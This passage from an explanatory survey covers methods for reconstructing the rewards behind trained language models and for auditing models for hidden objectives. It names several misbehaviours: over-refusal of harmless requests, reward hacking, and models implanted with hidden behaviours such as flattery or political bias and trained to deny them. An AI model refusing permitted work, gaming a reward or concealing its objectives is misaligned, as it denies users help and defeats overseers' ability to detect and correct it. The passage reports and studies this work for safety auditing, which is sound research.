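An analyst who read the last column as the designer's reward would wrongly conclude that the designer had included a bonus for choosing the right method and a penalty for choosing the wrong one. Adding up the steps of each answer avoids this error because the intermediate values cancel. The right method with a careful finish totals 0.52 and every other answer totals −0.48, which gives the correct difference of 1. Only V\* at the prompt, which equals β log Z(x), remains unknown.

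In language, this ambiguity covers the timing of every reward. The state contains all the text so far, so any reward the designer gives partway through could come at the end instead. If Φ(s) is minus the reward collected so far, and zero once the answer is complete, shaping cancels every intermediate reward and adds their total to the reward for the last token. A designer who gives 0.2 for each correct line of a proof as the model writes it therefore gets the same fully trained model as one who gives 0.2 per correct line at the end.

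The analyst can still recover differences in the total if β is known. If the designer subtracts 0.01 per token, for example, an answer of 200 tokens loses 1 more than an answer of 100. The time penalty in the two rooms was harder to identify because discounting made it look like a larger prize. The remaining difficulty here is that the reward model may also give shorter answers higher scores, and the analyst sees only the sum of the two effects.

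Rafailov and colleagues give a real example of token scores that nobody wrote. They used a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The altered words stood out in the log-ratio. This is useful for finding mistakes, but the training data compared only whole summaries, so the scores for single words came from the model's generalisation.

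They also show that any language model is optimal for some reward. The formula will therefore return a reward even for a model trained only to imitate human text, so getting a reward from it is no evidence that a designer put one in.

### Contrasting the two models' answers

An analyst who can sample answers but can't read their probabilities can estimate the log-ratio by training a network to tell the two models apart. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to look for reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in a reward to score well without doing what the designer wanted.

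For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the reference. Their network gives each answer a score R, and the probability it assigns to answer i being the trained model's is

exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

The unknown Z(x) and the reference probabilities provably cancel out of this expression, so ordinary classification training is enough. The ideal score is log(π/π₀) plus any function of the prompt, which equals the true reward divided by β, up to an additive constant for each prompt.

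In their main tests, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on each of five known reward models, then reconstructed each reward from 50,000 contrasting examples. The paper's introduction reports a rank correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every case, but its results table gives 0.81 to 0.89. The reconstructed rewards ordered 84 to 88 per cent of answer pairs correctly. In theory, 100 per cent is possible for answers to the same prompt, so the shortfall must come from limited data, an imperfect network or a trained model that had not reached the optimum.

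They then used the reconstructed rewards to train new models from the same starting point. GPT-4 compared the new models' answers with those of the original trained models, and picked the new models' answers 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of the time. According to the introduction, all five results are within 2 points of 50, but only three are. A separate comparison covers the performance of other ways of copying the model.

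| Model | Win rate against the original | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 18.2% | 2.15 |
| Imitation of the original's answers | 38.5% | 3.78 |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 48.1% | 4.41 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 49.6% | 4.52 |
| Original | 50.0% | 4.55 |

These are good results for copying behaviour, but they do not show that the reconstructed reward is the one the designer used. If retraining produced a different model, something would be wrong with the reconstruction or the training, but any reward that fits the original model's behaviour should reproduce that behaviour. A win rate near 50 per cent would be just as likely whether the designer had given all the reward at the end of the answer or spread it over the tokens.

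Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour and supports stable attributions to features. They add that reward differences between answers to the same prompt are uniquely determined. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to repair the model, because only those differences affect its choices.

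Beigi and colleagues break the reward into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features. These features describe the network they reconstructed, so they are limited evidence of which terms the designer used. Another network could give the same scores using different features, just as many different sets of terms can add up to the same total reward.

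Beigi and colleagues use 100 to 500 examples already labelled as hacked to find the features linked to hacking. A feature counts if it adds to the reward and its average contribution on these examples is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that wrote needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. Across three kinds of hacking, the combined score of such features ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In a model that was too cautious, penalising these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The researchers note that labelling the examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. The reconstructed reward alone could not have shown which features the designer would not want.

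### Reconstructing a reward against toxic text

Three related papers study smaller models trained to avoid toxic language. In the earliest, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used two versions of the language model Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. To reconstruct this reward, they fitted a linear score to the reference model's internal representation of a text, so that non-toxic texts would score higher than toxic ones by a set margin.

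The reconstructed rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Both were slightly more accurate than the true reward, so neither was a perfect copy, which would have had the same accuracy. The test measures agreement with toxicity labels, and the fitting procedure had already used pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, so it didn't have to identify toxicity as the relevant quality on its own.

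Retraining on the reconstructed rewards gave these rates of toxic output, averaged over 15 runs for the retrained models:

| Model | Before training | True reward | Reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the reconstructed reward clearly captured something that reduces toxicity. The larger model is a poor test because the original training had barely changed it.

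Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the saved versions classified the texts about equally well, but some gave large rewards to non-toxic text and others gave large penalties to toxic text. The researchers call this ambiguity "a strength" because practitioners can choose among or combine several plausible interpretations, which reflect the variety of human preferences. They add that limiting the range of the rewards would reduce the ambiguity.

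Having several candidate rewards is better than trusting one, but the differences between them came from the fitting procedure. The true reward was a single classifier, so there was no variety of preferences to recover. Whether a reward gives good answers positive scores or bad answers negative ones can also depend only on its overall level, which the behaviour doesn't determine.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on hard cases. For each of several small models, they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from its reference, and treated the trained model's answer as better. Their method looks for "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It then adds a correction to the reward and requires a wider gap between the two scores on those pairs.

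The stricter demands provably shrink the set of rewards that fit, but so would any extra constraint, including a false one. The true reward must still be in the smaller set, and here it may not be. Both models choose their answers at random, so the trained model sometimes gives the worse answer. In the example of polite, curt and rude answers, this happens in 12 per cent of pairs. The true reward ranks the trained model's answer lower in those pairs, so a method that treats this as an error and corrects it moves away from the true reward.

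The results fit this concern. Patel and colleagues measured the distance between the reconstructed scores and the true ones, after adjusting for level and scale. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 2 is the maximum. Standard methods had distances of 0.69 and 0.71. The version that found failures by itself and classified texts best was further away, at 0.82, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. Outside information about the task brought the reward closer to the true one. Versions that used true toxicity labels to find the failures had distances of 0.63 and 0.67.

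In a retraining test, the failure-aware reward reduced toxic output to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a standard reconstruction and 4 per cent for the true reward. It was therefore more useful for training than the standard reconstruction, but this does not show that it was closer to the reward the designer wrote. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake a real near-tie for an error.

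### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, object that earlier methods return a single, overconfident answer. They estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead. Each reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, taken from a language model's internal representation. They start from a broad prior over the weights and update it with pairs of answers from the trained and reference models. The probability that the first answer in a pair is the trained model's is

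1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(y₁) − R(y₂))))

This is the two-answer case of the formula in *IR³*, with α in place of 1/β, so it allows for the trained model sometimes giving the worse answer.

They tested the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For detoxification, the average reward under the distribution was higher for the trained model's answer in 75 per cent of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, where another reward model served as the true reward, both figures were about 73 per cent. These figures are hard to judge on their own, because even the true reward wouldn't be higher for the trained model's answer every time.

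Bou and colleagues respond to the identifiability problem by arguing that the width of the distribution measures the ambiguity, and that more evidence reduces it. They split the data into five batches and updated the distribution after each. The log determinant of the distribution's covariance, which they used to measure its volume, was −897 after the five rounds, compared with −196 for a single round. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 75 and 76 per cent.

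This narrowing is less informative than it looks. It must come from extra data or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues use to make the calculation feasible, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the same data arrive together or in five batches.

Even a correct distribution covers only the rewards the analyst allowed at the start. Here the reward is assumed to depend on the answer and not the prompt. This assumption removes the free number for each prompt, but it also means that "Paris" would get the same score as an answer to every question. The assumption holds for the detoxification test, where the true reward came from a classifier that was given only the output, but a reward for relevance must also depend on the prompt. If the designer used such a reward, the distribution could concentrate on a wrong one, just as the analyst of the two rooms became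 confident in a wrong reward after assuming that rewards depended only on the room.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in another setting. If an automatic judge favours long answers and nobody has unbiased human ratings, collecting more of the judge's judgements only makes the biased estimate more precise. Sonali Parbhoo co-wrote both this paper and *The Alignment Auditor*.

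Bou and colleagues also use the distribution to flag answers where the reward is unreliable. The variance of an answer's score had a correlation of 0.989 with the answer's distance from the training data, though much of this is arithmetic, since both quantities grow as the answer's features move away from their average. The variance was still useful when they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. It distinguished the affected answers from clean ones 86 to 88 per cent of the time, whereas an ordinary toxicity score did little better than chance. But a low variance means only that the answer resembles the training data, and all the rewards in the distribution could still be wrong.

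When Bou and colleagues retrained a model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward. A reconstructed reward evidently needs to do more than predict which model wrote an answer, because a new model in training can produce text unlike anything in the original pairs. Retraining exposed a bad reconstruction, but it couldn't identify a unique good one. Bou and colleagues list the linear reward, the fixed features and the reliance on a classifier as limitations.

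### Audits that use more than ordinary answers

Researchers can also look for a hidden objective without reconstructing a reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools, and three of them found it.

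Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger one for automated investigators. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used either weaker or stronger training to teach each version not to admit to its behaviour.

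An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted up to ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus direct control of the text format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same control, with a second model writing varied prompts: forcing the start of a reply | 51.6% |
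| The same: having the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| The same: having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Control over the text format therefore made the largest difference, but only when a second model helped the agent use it. Without that help, the agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

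Access to the models' internal activity helped less. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, tools that gave this access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Individual tools could still make a large difference. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about governance. It succeeded in 15 attempts using plain-text continuation with a second model's help.

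How a model acquired its behaviour mattered at least as much as the tools. Plain-text continuation with help succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on models that learned their behaviour from documents. On models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These tools succeed by putting the model in situations that never arise in ordinary use. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the company Anthropic. When the agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. The invented users were a trace of the training data. Reconstructing the reward from ordinary answers would miss that trace, because a chat model normally writes only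 its own side of a conversation.

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours by training on examples and documents, so there was no numerical reward for the agent to find, and a correct guess was a description in words. They caution that behaviours implanted by such narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that emerge in other ways. An auditor who discovers that a model flatters its users has learned something that a reward score might not show. But the auditor would still need the training records to find out whether a designer rewarded flattery on purpose or the reward model picked it up from people's comparisons.
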